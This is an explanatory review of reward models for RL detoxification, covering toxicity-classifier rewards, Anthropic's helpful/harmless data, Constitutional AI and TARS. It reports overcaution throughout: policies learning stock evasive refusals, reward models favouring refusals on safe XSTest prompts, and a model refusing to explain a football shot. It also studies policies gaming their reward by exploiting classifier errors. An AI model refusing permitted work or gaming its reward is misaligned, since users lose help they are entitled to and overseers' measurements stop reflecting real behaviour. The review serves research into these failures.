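Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* describes a complete training run with Meta's classifier as the reward model. The team trained three models that continue text, with 125 million, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. They used only prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, because rewards would have varied little on harmless prompts. Each model received 10 to 15 tokens of a prompt and generated 30 more.

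The reward was the raw logit for the label "neutral". Hugging Face also tried the softmax probability of that label and the logarithm of the toxicity score, and found that training converged much more smoothly with the raw logit.

The shape of the softmax function may explain this. When the neutral logit rises slightly, the neutral probability $p$ rises by that amount times $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.02 at $p = 0.98$. Once most responses are civil, their probabilities are nearly identical and the gradient almost vanishes. The curve is just as flat near $p = 0$, so the reward barely rises when a policy moves from vicious text to merely nasty text.

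A logit doesn't level off in this way, so it can separate civil answers too sharply. As an invented example, take two civil answers with neutral logits of 4 and 8, both with a toxic logit of 0. Their probabilities of being neutral are 98.2% and 99.97%. With β at 1 and the probability as the reward, the optimal policy raises the second answer's likelihood relative to the first by about 2%. With the logit as the reward, it raises it by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. The labels don't rank one civil answer above another, yet the logit reward strongly favours whatever vocabulary or subject matter increases the classifier's confidence. If bland text has that effect, the policy will become blander, and only the KL penalty limits how far this goes.

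Using the neutral logit alone as the reward has another quirk. The usual training loss depends only on the gap between the classifier's logits, so training doesn't fix their common level. If a rewording raises both logits by three points, the estimated probability of toxicity stays the same but the reward goes up by three. Using the neutral logit minus the toxic logit would avoid this, and the reward still wouldn't level off. Developers face a related choice when a safety judge supplies the reward, between using its probability and using its yes/no verdict.

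### What the published results show

Hugging Face tested the models by prompting them with toxic comments from a different dataset, and scored 400 continuations from each model. The table also gives the standard error of each fall in toxicity, calculated from the published standard deviations.

| Model | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after | Fall | Standard error of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
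| GPT-Neo, 125M parameters | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7B parameters | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.019 |
| GPT-J, 6B parameters | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.019 | 0.021 |

For the 6B model the standard deviations were 0.3033 before training and 0.2798 after it, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3033^2+0.2798^2}{400}}\approx 0.021$$

The fall of 0.019 is smaller than one standard error. If training had changed nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 36% of the time. The falls for the two smaller models are about 2.5 and 5 standard errors, so they are much harder to attribute to chance. This calculation treats all samples as independent. If the original and trained models continued the same comments, a paired comparison could be more precise, but it would need the individual scores.

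Hugging Face says the gap is less clear for the 6B model. To fit that model on one graphics card, the team froze some of its layers and shared them between the policy and the reference model, which limited what training could change. The team suggests sharing fewer layers and using larger mini-batches.

The untrained 125M model has a mean score of 0.163 and a published standard deviation of 0.300. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest standard deviation possible with that mean is 0.369, which occurs if every score is exactly 0 or 1. Most of the model's continuations therefore probably scored close to zero while a minority scored very high, and the mean mainly reflects the size of that minority.

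It is unclear which classifier produced these figures. Hugging Face says it used its own toxicity metric, which, according to its documentation, defaults to Meta's classifier, the same one that supplied the reward. But the evaluation script, younesbelkada's *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models* (2023), loads an altered copy of the metric and passes it the name of a Danish hate-speech model. In *The example script seems to not work*, the developer reports that the standard metric crashed with the Danish model because the label names didn't match. If Meta's classifier scored the continuations, part of the improvement may only show that PPO increased the reward it was optimizing. The scores may be unreliable if they came from the Danish model, because the continuations were in English.

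Researchers have often used the same classifier to detoxify a model and to evaluate the result. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Perspective both supplied the labels for detoxification methods such as DExperts, which steers a model's word choice as it generates text, and scored the results. Such a test can't detect a policy that exploits the classifier's mistakes, because the test makes the same mistakes.

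Hugging Face published no measure of content for any of the three models. The 2.7B model's toxicity fell by half, but its outputs may have either expressed similar content more politely or contained less substance, as has happened with other detoxified models. Hugging Face does advise developers to compare the fairness and diversity of outputs before using such models.

### A course lab on dialogue summaries

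It's hard to say what a free continuation should contain. A lab in a DeepLearning.AI course uses Meta's classifier for dialogue summarisation, where this is much clearer. The policy is a model already trained to summarise dialogues, and PPO rewards it with the classifier's logit for "not hate". A learner asks in the course forum thread *Lab 3, 2.2 Reward Model* how to extend this reward to other criteria. Accuracy would be an obvious candidate, since an almost empty summary also contains nothing hateful.

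The lab joins each dialogue to its summary before passing them to the classifier, so in this case the score depends on the prompt too. Abuse in the original dialogue can therefore lower the score of a harmless summary. The score still doesn't measure faithfulness, because the classifier was trained only to recognise hate.

Only the KL penalty encourages good summaries, by keeping the policy close to a model that already writes them. The dialogues contain little hate, so the reward has little to correct. At the end, the lab uses the same classifier to compare toxicity before and after training, and displays pairs of summaries with their rewards. A learner could notice missing facts by reading the pairs, but neither the reward nor the toxicity score would detect them.

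### Errors that become training signals

When a developer uses a toxicity classifier as a reward model, a false alarm makes the language model less likely to produce that whole type of sentence, whereas in moderation it affects only one comment.

Some false alarms come from the composition of the training data. Vidgen and colleagues explain that words such as "gay" appear much more often in toxic training text than elsewhere, so classifiers associate the word itself with toxicity. Classifiers make a similar mistake with slurs that someone quotes to object to them, or that the targeted group has reclaimed. Sap and colleagues documented the bias against African American English in academic classifiers in 2019, and according to Hartmann and colleagues, later work found the same bias in Perspective. Used as a reward model, such a classifier would favour an answer that avoids mentioning gay people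 over an equally civil and more relevant one that mentions them.

Classifiers can also miss abuse that contains misspellings, and they often miss hate that takes background knowledge to recognize. Their errors vary by language too. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Training a multilingual policy on those scores would strongly discourage the English insult but barely discourage the Hindi one.

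Faal and Schmitt tried to build a reward model with less identity bias by training a BERT encoder with 110 million parameters on six tasks at once. One task was to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, another was to identify the kind of toxicity, and the other four were to recognise mentions of gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation. Representing identity separately was meant to make the classifier less likely to confuse it with toxicity. Training began with the five harder tasks and added the toxic/non-toxic task after two passes through the data. Only the toxic/non-toxic output served as the reward.

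The policy was the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Faal and Schmitt set a target for its KL divergence from the original model and adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. They then used Perspective to score 20 continuations per prompt. For toxic prompts, the share with at least one toxic continuation fell from 70% to 4%. It fell from 45% to 2% both for prompts about African Americans and for prompts about religion.

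These reductions are large, and they were measured with a different classifier from the reward model, although both classifiers reflect Jigsaw's approach to labelling toxicity. The effect of the identity tasks is less certain. The comparison methods were the original GPT-2, further training on non-toxic text and two techniques that steer generation. None used reinforcement learning with an ordinary single-task classifier, so the comparisons can't separate the contribution of the six tasks from that of PPO.

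Faal and Schmitt also reported perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. It improved from 83 to 78 for prompts about African Americans but worsened from 71 to 95 for prompts about religion. They concluded that the text about religion no longer resembled existing writing on the subject. Perplexity measures fluency, so it doesn't show whether the continuations still contained information about the people in the prompts.

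*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that many guard models, which judge whether a response is harmful, treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. It linked this to training data in which refusals are almost always labeled safe. A developer who used such a guard as a reward model could reward refusal wording whether or not the response is safe.

### Rare outputs that training no longer reaches

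Even with an accurate classifier, the last toxic responses are hard to remove, because the policy samples them less and less often and so receives fewer updates against them.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a very small experiment in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and limited its output to two tokens. The reward was a toxicity classifier's logit for "non-toxic". An output counted as bad if it contained a word from a fixed list, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, the team could calculate the total probability of a bad output instead of estimating it from samples.

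PPO and a simpler RL algorithm both reduced that probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. The team's own method, RePULSe, kept reducing it and reached a much lower level. The average reward was nearly identical for all the methods, so a developer who watched only the reward curve would have missed the difference.

For example, suppose one response in 10,000 contains a slur and scores ten points lower than the rest. Eliminating slurs would raise the average reward by 0.001. A test with 400 responses, as in Hugging Face's example, would contain no slurs 96% of the time.

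RePULSe trains a second language model to find bad outputs. This model learns to sample from the distribution

$$\sigma(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\gamma\,r(x,y)}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly it concentrates on low scores. The formula resembles the one for the optimal policy, but the minus sign favours low-scoring responses, and the starting point is the current policy instead of the reference model. Each training step then combines an ordinary RL update with one that directly lowers the probability of the bad outputs the second model has found. This takes about twice as much computation per step, so Zhao and colleagues gave RePULSe half as many updates as the other methods.

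They also tested RePULSe on chat models with 135 million and about one billion parameters, using 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. It gave a better trade-off between average reward, including the KL penalty, and the rate of bad outputs, at least where that rate was already low. Preference reward models supplied the reward, and an output counted as bad if the same reward model scored it below a threshold. The tests therefore measured how often outputs scored low, which reflects toxicity only to the extent that the reward models penalised it.

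The advantage also depended on the length of training. With weaker KL penalties, where policies take longer to settle, RePULSe after two passes through the prompts was far behind ordinary RL after four. Zhao and colleagues add that the second model is in effect trained to be harmful, so a developer who used the method with a capable model would have to keep that second model secure.

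## Reward models trained on human comparisons

A preference reward model receives the prompt as well as the response, so unlike a typical toxicity classifier, it can give a higher score to a reply that answers the question. Whether it does so depends on its training comparisons. The prompts determine which situations the comparisons cover, and the instructions determine what annotators look for. If neither reply in a pair is both safe and informative, the annotator's choice can't teach the reward model to favour such a reply.

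### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

The best-known example is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes two sets of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. The workers chatted with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. For the first set, workers asked for help with tasks such as writing or planning and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the second, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which training then treated as the worse one. The labels in the second set therefore don't distinguish toxicity from other kinds of harm.

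The main collection had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Workers used their own definitions of "helpful" and "harmful". Anthropic vetted the workers' writing but not their judgment, and its researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

Bai and colleagues didn't expect workers to check facts, and noticed that workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. The reward models had a similar weakness. They were right on 86% of a set of comparisons written by hand, but made three confident mistakes, all of which scored a misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. The worst was on a question about how US presidential elections work. A long, fluent reply that gave the wrong number of electors scored much higher than one that admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The team points out that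 people wrote these replies, whereas the reward models had trained only on replies from language models.

### How the evasive reply won

Suppose a user asks how to silence every smoke alarm in a block of flats so that the tenants sleep through a fire. One reply is "I can't answer that." Another refuses, explains that people could die, and offers to help find out why the alarms keep going off. A worker asked to choose the more harmful reply will hardly ever pick the first, because nothing in it could do harm. The second gives the worker more to object to, and the instructions don't let the worker credit it for being more useful.

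Even a slight tendency of this kind can have a large effect. If workers pick the longer refusal as the more harmful one in 60% of such pairs, the Bradley–Terry model scores the short refusal higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. With Anthropic's KL coefficient of 0.001, that difference would, at the optimum, multiply the short refusal's probability relative to the long one by about $e^{405}$. Real training stops far short of this, but the KL penalty did little to slow it down. Anthropic put the typical divergence below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points.

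Many of Anthropic's early policies gave the same exaggerated response to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought harmlessness was easier to learn than helpfulness, because the policy only had to recognise a risky request and produce a stock refusal, whereas being helpful meant doing the task. As training went on, the policy's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary range.

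Continuing each chat from the more harmful reply added to the problem, because it left the data with little guidance on how to respond well to a hostile user after the first turn. The team chose this design to explore fully how vulnerable its models were to provocation. The team partly fixed the evasiveness by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF. It advised others to let workers pick the reply that moves the conversation in a better direction, although workers in early versions of the experiment had sometimes found it confusing to provoke harmful replies and then pick the least harmful one.

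### Constitutional AI

Later in 2022, Anthropic tried to train an assistant that would refuse harmful requests but explain why. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) blamed the earlier assistant's evasiveness on crowdworkers' choices. They replaced human harmlessness labels with choices made by a language model using written principles.

The process starts with a model trained only to be helpful. It answers a provocative prompt, criticises its own answer under one of 16 principles, and rewrites it. The team then fine-tunes a fresh model on the rewritten answers. This model generates pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and a second language model, the feedback model, chooses between them in a multiple-choice question. Under one principle, it chooses the less harmful reply, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Such a person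 would probably explain a refusal, so this wording favours the fuller reply, which the earlier instructions didn't.

The feedback model's choices come with probabilities, and the team trained the preference reward model on those. Let $q$ be the probability that the first reply is better and $\Delta$ the first reply's score minus the second's. The usual loss for such a target is

$$\mathcal{L}=-q\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

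The loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is $\Delta=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the preference probability. A probability of 70% therefore leads to a gap of about 0.85 points, whereas a plain win-or-loss label would keep pushing the scores further apart. Probabilities gave much better results than these labels. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so the team restricted them to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at about 0.4 points. Without the cap, policies learned to give more extreme responses.

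The final reward model in "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by humans. At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers rated the resulting policies as less harmful than policies trained on human labels for both qualities. The paper describes the new policies as virtually never evasive.

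Part of this advantage came from a change in the raters' instructions. Anthropic told the new raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, but the older policy's reward model was trained on choices made without that instruction. The older policy's harmlessness rating fell late in training, and the team suspected that the policy was becoming more evasive. A separate model that scored absolute harm on 64 prompts showed the same policy becoming less harmful. The policy's rating could fall while its replies became safer because the raters were also judging evasiveness.

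Over-optimisation persisted in a different form. Policies trained for too long could be overly harsh or add a line such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy gave a clear no and then assured the user of their own worth. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help, although the team judged this only by reading samples.

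### Helpful, harmless and mixed training compared

Both Anthropic papers describe models much weaker than today's, but their comparison data is still widely used. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) count more than 500 public reward models trained on this data. They trained 54 more to see what reward models learn from each half of it. They started from six small language models (three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2) and trained each on the helpful data, the harmless data or both, with three random seeds. They then tested the reward models on pairs and sets of responses from existing benchmarks.

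XSTest gave the clearest contrast. Refusing is the right response in 154 of its pairs, while the other 250 have prompts that contain alarming words but are safe to answer. The last column of the table combines the two results, weighted by number of pairs.

| Training data | Correct where refusing is right | Correct where answering is right | Correct on all 404 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 41% |
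| Helpful only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 61% |
| Mixed | 86.1% | 63.9% | 72% |

The harmless-only reward models' 5.8% accuracy is far below the 50% expected by chance, and means they scored the refusal higher on about 94% of the safe prompts. They had mostly learned to favour refusals, which also explains their near-perfect result on the unsafe prompts. A policy trained on such scores would probably refuse far too much, although Tanwar and Atanasova didn't train any policies. Bai and colleagues saw the same reversal in 2022, when reward models trained on only one half of the data did significantly worse than chance on the other half.

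To measure what mixed training loses, Tanwar and Atanasova took the test items that at least one of the two specialised reward models got right and calculated the share that the mixed model also got right. This share, which they call behavioural retention, averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. They conclude that the two objectives interfere with each other.

These averages understate the mixed models' performance. If one specialist nearly always favours refusals and the other nearly always favours answers, at least one of them will be right on almost every pair, so retention will be close to ordinary accuracy. This happened on XSTest, where retention was 0.86 for prompts that should be refused and 0.68 for prompts that should be answered. No single specialist matched both figures, and the mixed models had the best overall results on XSTest.

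The mixed models' results were more worrying on two other sets of requests that a model should refuse. They scored the refusal higher for 87% of offensive requests but only 42% of dangerous ones, compared with 99% and 96% for the harmless-only models. A developer who tested a mixed reward model only on offensive requests could therefore miss its tendency to reward help with dangerous ones.

The harmless-only models also did surprisingly well on some tests of answer quality. LLMBar's adversarial sets contain pairs of replies in which the worse one looks helpful but is misleading or poor. On one of these sets, the harmless-only models chose the better reply 74% of the time, compared with 23% for the helpful-only models and 21% for the mixed ones. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deceptive answers.

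On the easy pairs from AlpacaEval, an ordinary test of answer quality, the harmless-only models were right only 18% of the time and the helpful-only models 87%. This suggests that the harmless-only models tend to mark down whatever looks helpful, which would also explain their success on LLMBar, a test built to penalise superficial helpfulness. If so, they didn't recognise the better answer in either test, and using one to improve answer quality would be a mistake despite its LLMBar results.

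Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the conflict inside the reward models by identifying the neurons, the individual units of the network, that were most active on each kind of data. The sets for the helpful-only and harmless-only models overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice as large as either specific group, which explains only part of the difference.

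They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialised model into the mixed model and scored whether the two changes moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). The average score was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, and −0.04 on helpfulness tasks, compared with +0.09. The evidence that the two objectives conflict in the shared neurons therefore comes almost entirely from harmlessness tasks.

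It is unclear how much of this applies to larger reward models. The largest one in the study had 1.7 billion parameters, and all 54 were trained on the same 2022 data. Within the SmolLM2 family, mixing the data reduced accuracy less in larger models. On held-out comparisons, the mixed models were about six points less accurate than the average of the two specialists at 135 million parameters, four points at 360 million and one point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. A developer with a large reward model has some reason to expect a milder conflict, but would still need to test the model on safe requests that look dangerous.

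### When a preference reward barely reduces toxicity

A reward model trained on general preferences can also leave toxicity almost unchanged. Bai and colleagues note that InstructGPT, an early example, was trained without separate harmlessness data. In OpenAI's tests with RealToxicityPrompts, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. One would expect this if the reward had mainly taught the policy to follow instructions.

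In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues measured toxicity at each stage of training for four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on the chosen replies from about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, then trained them further on the comparisons with either PPO or Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). On about 1,200 prompts selected because they easily draw toxic continuations, toxicity rose slightly after the first stage and fell slightly after the second. The net change varied between models and was probably within the margin of error. They saw the same pattern with non-toxic prompts and with system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour.

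The comparisons help explain this result. According to Perspective API, the chosen replies had an average toxicity of 0.13, with 5.7% scoring above 0.5, while the rejected replies averaged 0.18, with 8.6% above 0.5. Fine-tuning on the chosen replies therefore taught the models some toxic text, and later training on the comparisons only weakly discouraged it. At most 14.3% of pairs (5.7% plus 8.6%) could include a reply that scored above 0.5. In the remaining pairs, the workers must have based their choices on something other than a clear difference in abuse.

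Low toxicity can also hide other problems, such as agreement with stereotypes, which a toxicity classifier may miss when the wording is polite. The team asked the same models whether they agreed with stereotypes about demographic groups. The share of statements they agreed with rose from less than 40% to more than 80%. Most of the increase came from the fine-tuning stage, so the reward model was not the main cause. The team suspects that helpfulness data encourage a model to agree with users.

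### Length, style and dialect

Reward models also learn unintended preferences from annotators' choices, including the familiar bias towards longer answers and others related to how answers are presented.

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found a case where a preference for style reduced the quality of answers. To save money, they had ChatGPT label the comparisons instead of having people do it. ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers, even for problems where correctness mattered most. Its choices matched human labels 78% of the time on open questions, but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions.

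After RL training on these labels, human evaluators preferred the policy's answers more often than before, but the share of answers they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. The team attributes the higher preference mainly to better style and the lower satisfaction to less correct answers. Checking final answers against known solutions before labelling raised the labels' accuracy to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions. After training on these more accurate labels, the share of satisfactory answers was 2.08 percentage points higher than before RL. Both changes are small, since the test had only 240 prompts. With one answer per prompt, they amount to a loss of 11 satisfactory answers and a gain of five.

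Dialect can also bias scores, in reward models as well as toxicity classifiers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, also called African American English. They took 1,843 non-code items from RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. They used published rules to change the grammar and spelling of the prompts and responses to match the dialect. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

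All 17 reward models ranked the responses less accurately in the dialect version. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average and by seven at most, and 12 of the falls were statistically significant. In the iPhone example, one reward model correctly gave the refusal the higher score in mainstream English, but in the dialect version it gave a higher score to a reply that gave the PIN as "1234". Another reward model made the opposite error when the prompt asked where to have a sick dog put down. It gave a higher score to a supportive answer in mainstream English but to a flat refusal in the dialect version.

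Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same response in African American Language and in mainstream English. Every reward model gave the mainstream version a higher score on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The gap persisted when the prompt was in African American Language, so training on these scores would push a policy to answer in mainstream English even when the user writes in another dialect.

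Human-written text gave a much less consistent result. On 2,365 pairs of mostly social media posts and their mainstream equivalents, nine reward models scored African American Language significantly higher and six scored mainstream English significantly higher. This test has weaknesses too, because the texts had no prompts and didn't resemble the responses that reward models normally score. But the rule-based versions may have lost points for sounding odd. In an earlier check of the spelling rules, speakers of the dialect rated the converted text 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. Comparisons written by speakers of the dialect, with prompts, would help separate a bias against the dialect from a penalty for awkward text.

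It is also unclear which dialect a policy should reply in. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The fall in accuracy is easier to judge, because users who write in the dialect need correct and safe answers as much as anyone else.

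## How training for low toxicity can empty answers of content

A policy can get a good toxicity score by changing its tone while keeping the facts, or by dropping the facts. Suppose someone writes, "My neighbour is gay and keeps getting abusive letters. What can he do?" A good answer would say that he should keep the letters and report them, and that the police may treat them as a hate crime. Each of the invented replies below leaves out some of that content, but a toxicity classifier would probably still score it well.

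| What goes wrong | Example | Why training can favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | "I can't help with abusive content." | One stock sentence avoids a low score on almost any prompt. |
| Answering off topic | "Good neighbours make a street a happier place." | The classifier usually receives only the response, so missing the question costs nothing. |
| Saying less | "He could ask somebody for help." | Each extra sentence risks a low score and earns nothing. |
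| Avoiding a subject or group | "He should keep the letters and report them." | Words such as "gay" are common in the toxic text that classifiers learn from. |
| Losing variety | The same three lines of advice for every question about harassment | Optimisation gathers probability on the few replies that score slightly higher. |

Each extra sentence raises the risk of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, a harmless ten-sentence answer has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once.

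The KL penalty for avoiding a subject is also small. Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers mention gay people, and a policy drops those answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Its KL divergence from the reference model is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 for the whole response, so with β at 0.05 the penalty is about 0.005. If the classifier scores the dropped answers only 0.1 lower than the others, dropping them raises the average reward by 0.01, about twice the penalty. The optimal policy would still mention gay people in about 1.5% of answers.

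### TARS and the collapse on harmful prompts

The most detailed account of content loss during RL concerns harmfulness rather than abusive wording. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to reason in writing before it answers. They call the method TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety).

TARS starts with light fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful prompts, using about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The model learns the format and some useful habits from these examples, which don't have to be perfectly safe. GRPO then trains the model further, with eight responses per prompt and β at 0.001.

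For harmful prompts, the reward comes from OpenAI's moderation service. It receives only the final answer and returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of several categories, such as harassment, hate, violence and sexual content. With $s_i$ as the score for category $i$, the safety reward is

$$r_s=\begin{cases}1, & \max_i s_i<0.1\\[2pt] 1-\max_i s_i, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An answer whose worst category score is 0.05 gets the full point, and one whose worst score is 0.4 gets 0.6. Kim and colleagues set the threshold for the full point at 0.1 to give the model more freedom to explore.

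In early runs that used only harmful prompts, the reward soon reached its ceiling and responses became much shorter, because the reward function gave no extra credit for explanation. When a prompt asks how to make a Molotov cocktail, a bare "I'm sorry", a remark that cocktails are sweet and a blank response can all earn the full point, the same as a refusal that explains the danger.

GRPO's way of computing advantages doesn't favor informative answers either. If seven of the eight responses receive a reward of 1 and the moderation service flags the eighth, each of the seven gets an advantage of about +0.38, whether it is a careful explanation or blank. Once all eight receive 1, every advantage is zero and the reward stops influencing the policy on that prompt. A careful explanation may even score worse than a blank response, since Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged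 some refusals that mentioned weapons.

This training also worsened answers to harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues asked a model trained this way, "How do I shoot a goal in football?" In its written reasoning, the model treated the question as a possible request for help with injuring another player. It then replied that it was there to promote "positive and respectful interactions" and invited questions about football, but didn't explain how to shoot a goal.

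When some of the fine-tuning examples had empty reasoning, RL produced a model that skipped its reasoning and refused outright to answer the football question. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the shortest kind of reasoning in its fine-tuning data. The model's reasoning became less varied, but they didn't measure how varied its final answers were.

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on harmful prompts can change its answer about football. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict this because it treats each prompt separately. These early runs included no harmless prompts that could have corrected the habit, though including them may not be enough. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes a related experiment that rewarded a model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning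 on harmful prompts, provided that its answer was safe. When a single reward covered the whole response, the harmful reasoning spread to ordinary requests and made those answers less helpful, even though ordinary requests had their own helpfulness reward.

### Repairing TARS with harmless prompts

Kim and colleagues kept the safety reward for harmful prompts and added two kinds of harmless prompt. Half were ordinary requests from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The other half came from OR-Bench and were ambiguous, meaning that they sounded dangerous but were safe to answer. A preference reward model called GRM scored the answers to both kinds. The full reward is

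$$r_{\text{total}}=r_f\cdot\begin{cases}r_s, & \text{for harmful prompts}\\[2pt] r_n=\sigma\big(\mathrm{GRM}(x,y)\big), & \text{for harmless prompts}\end{cases}$$

where $r_f$ is 1 if the response marks off its reasoning correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

The team trained each model on 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. The 30% mixture, for example, had 600 harmful prompts, 700 ordinary requests and 700 ambiguous ones. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer on HarmBench, but it also made the model refuse more of XSTest's safe prompts and shortened its reasoning.

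The team also trained models without some parts of the recipe. RL without written reasoning gave a worse trade-off between safety and refusals. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which learned from fixed examples of reasoning, did worse still. Changing the mixture had little effect on their safety. Leaving out the ambiguous prompts increased refusals without much change in safety, most clearly when at least half of the prompts were harmful.

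A heavier first stage of fine-tuning, with twice as many passes through the data and a learning rate about three times as high, also worsened the trade-off between low toxicity and informativeness. It made the model's responses less varied before RL began, and the range of trade-offs after RL was narrower. RL can only reinforce answers that the policy generates, so a less varied policy is less likely to produce one that is both safe and informative.

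In the comparison most useful for choosing a reward model, Kim and colleagues replaced the safety reward with GRM on harmful prompts. The resulting models lay on nearly the same trade-off curve as those trained with mixed prompts and separate rewards. When they used GRM on harmful prompts and mixed in an equal number of harmless ones, the results moved but the curve was equivalent. They preferred separate rewards because varying the mixture then covered a wider range, including greater safety with more refusals. Changing either the reward or the prompt mix gave a similar improvement, so the collapse seems to require both a score that ignores content and a training set without harmless prompts.

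These results measure whether a model answers, not whether the answer is good. After training with equal shares of harmful and harmless prompts, the model answered the football question at length, under eight headings, but gave wrong advice. It recommended aiming for the top of the crossbar and warned that referees penalise shots aimed at the back of the net. The answer still counts as a success on XSTest because the model didn't refuse. The model did about as well as the original Qwen model on three tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, so the training hadn't caused a broad loss of ability.

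The fix was also incomplete. Kim and Kumar trained a model with their own version of the TARS reward, and it scored 0.892 on a combined measure of safety and compliance, compared with 0.930 for their new method, which rewards the reasoning and the answer separately. Compliance was the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model didn't refuse. The combined measure is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates, so a model can do badly on one rate and still get a fairly high score. A model that refused everything would score 0 for compliance and 1 for safety, but 0.71 overall.

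### What filtering and steering did in 2021

The best-known evidence that reducing toxicity itself can remove content comes from two 2021 papers. The teams mostly filtered text or steered a model's word choice as it wrote. Neither used RLHF, and their models were small by today's standards.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They trained other versions after removing every document with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They also tried two methods that act during generation. One drew up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly civil, or the best-rated of the four if none passed. The other, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust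 the model's internal activity as it generates text. Combining all three methods cut the share of non-toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 44% to 1%.

The team measured the harm from filtering with the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. The strictest filter raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.47 (7%) on the least toxic documents and from 2.62 to 3.52 (34%) on the most toxic. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from a long context, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. A model less than a third of the size, trained on unfiltered text, scored 41.9%. Some of the damage may come from less training text, and training a model on a random 22% of C4 would show how much.

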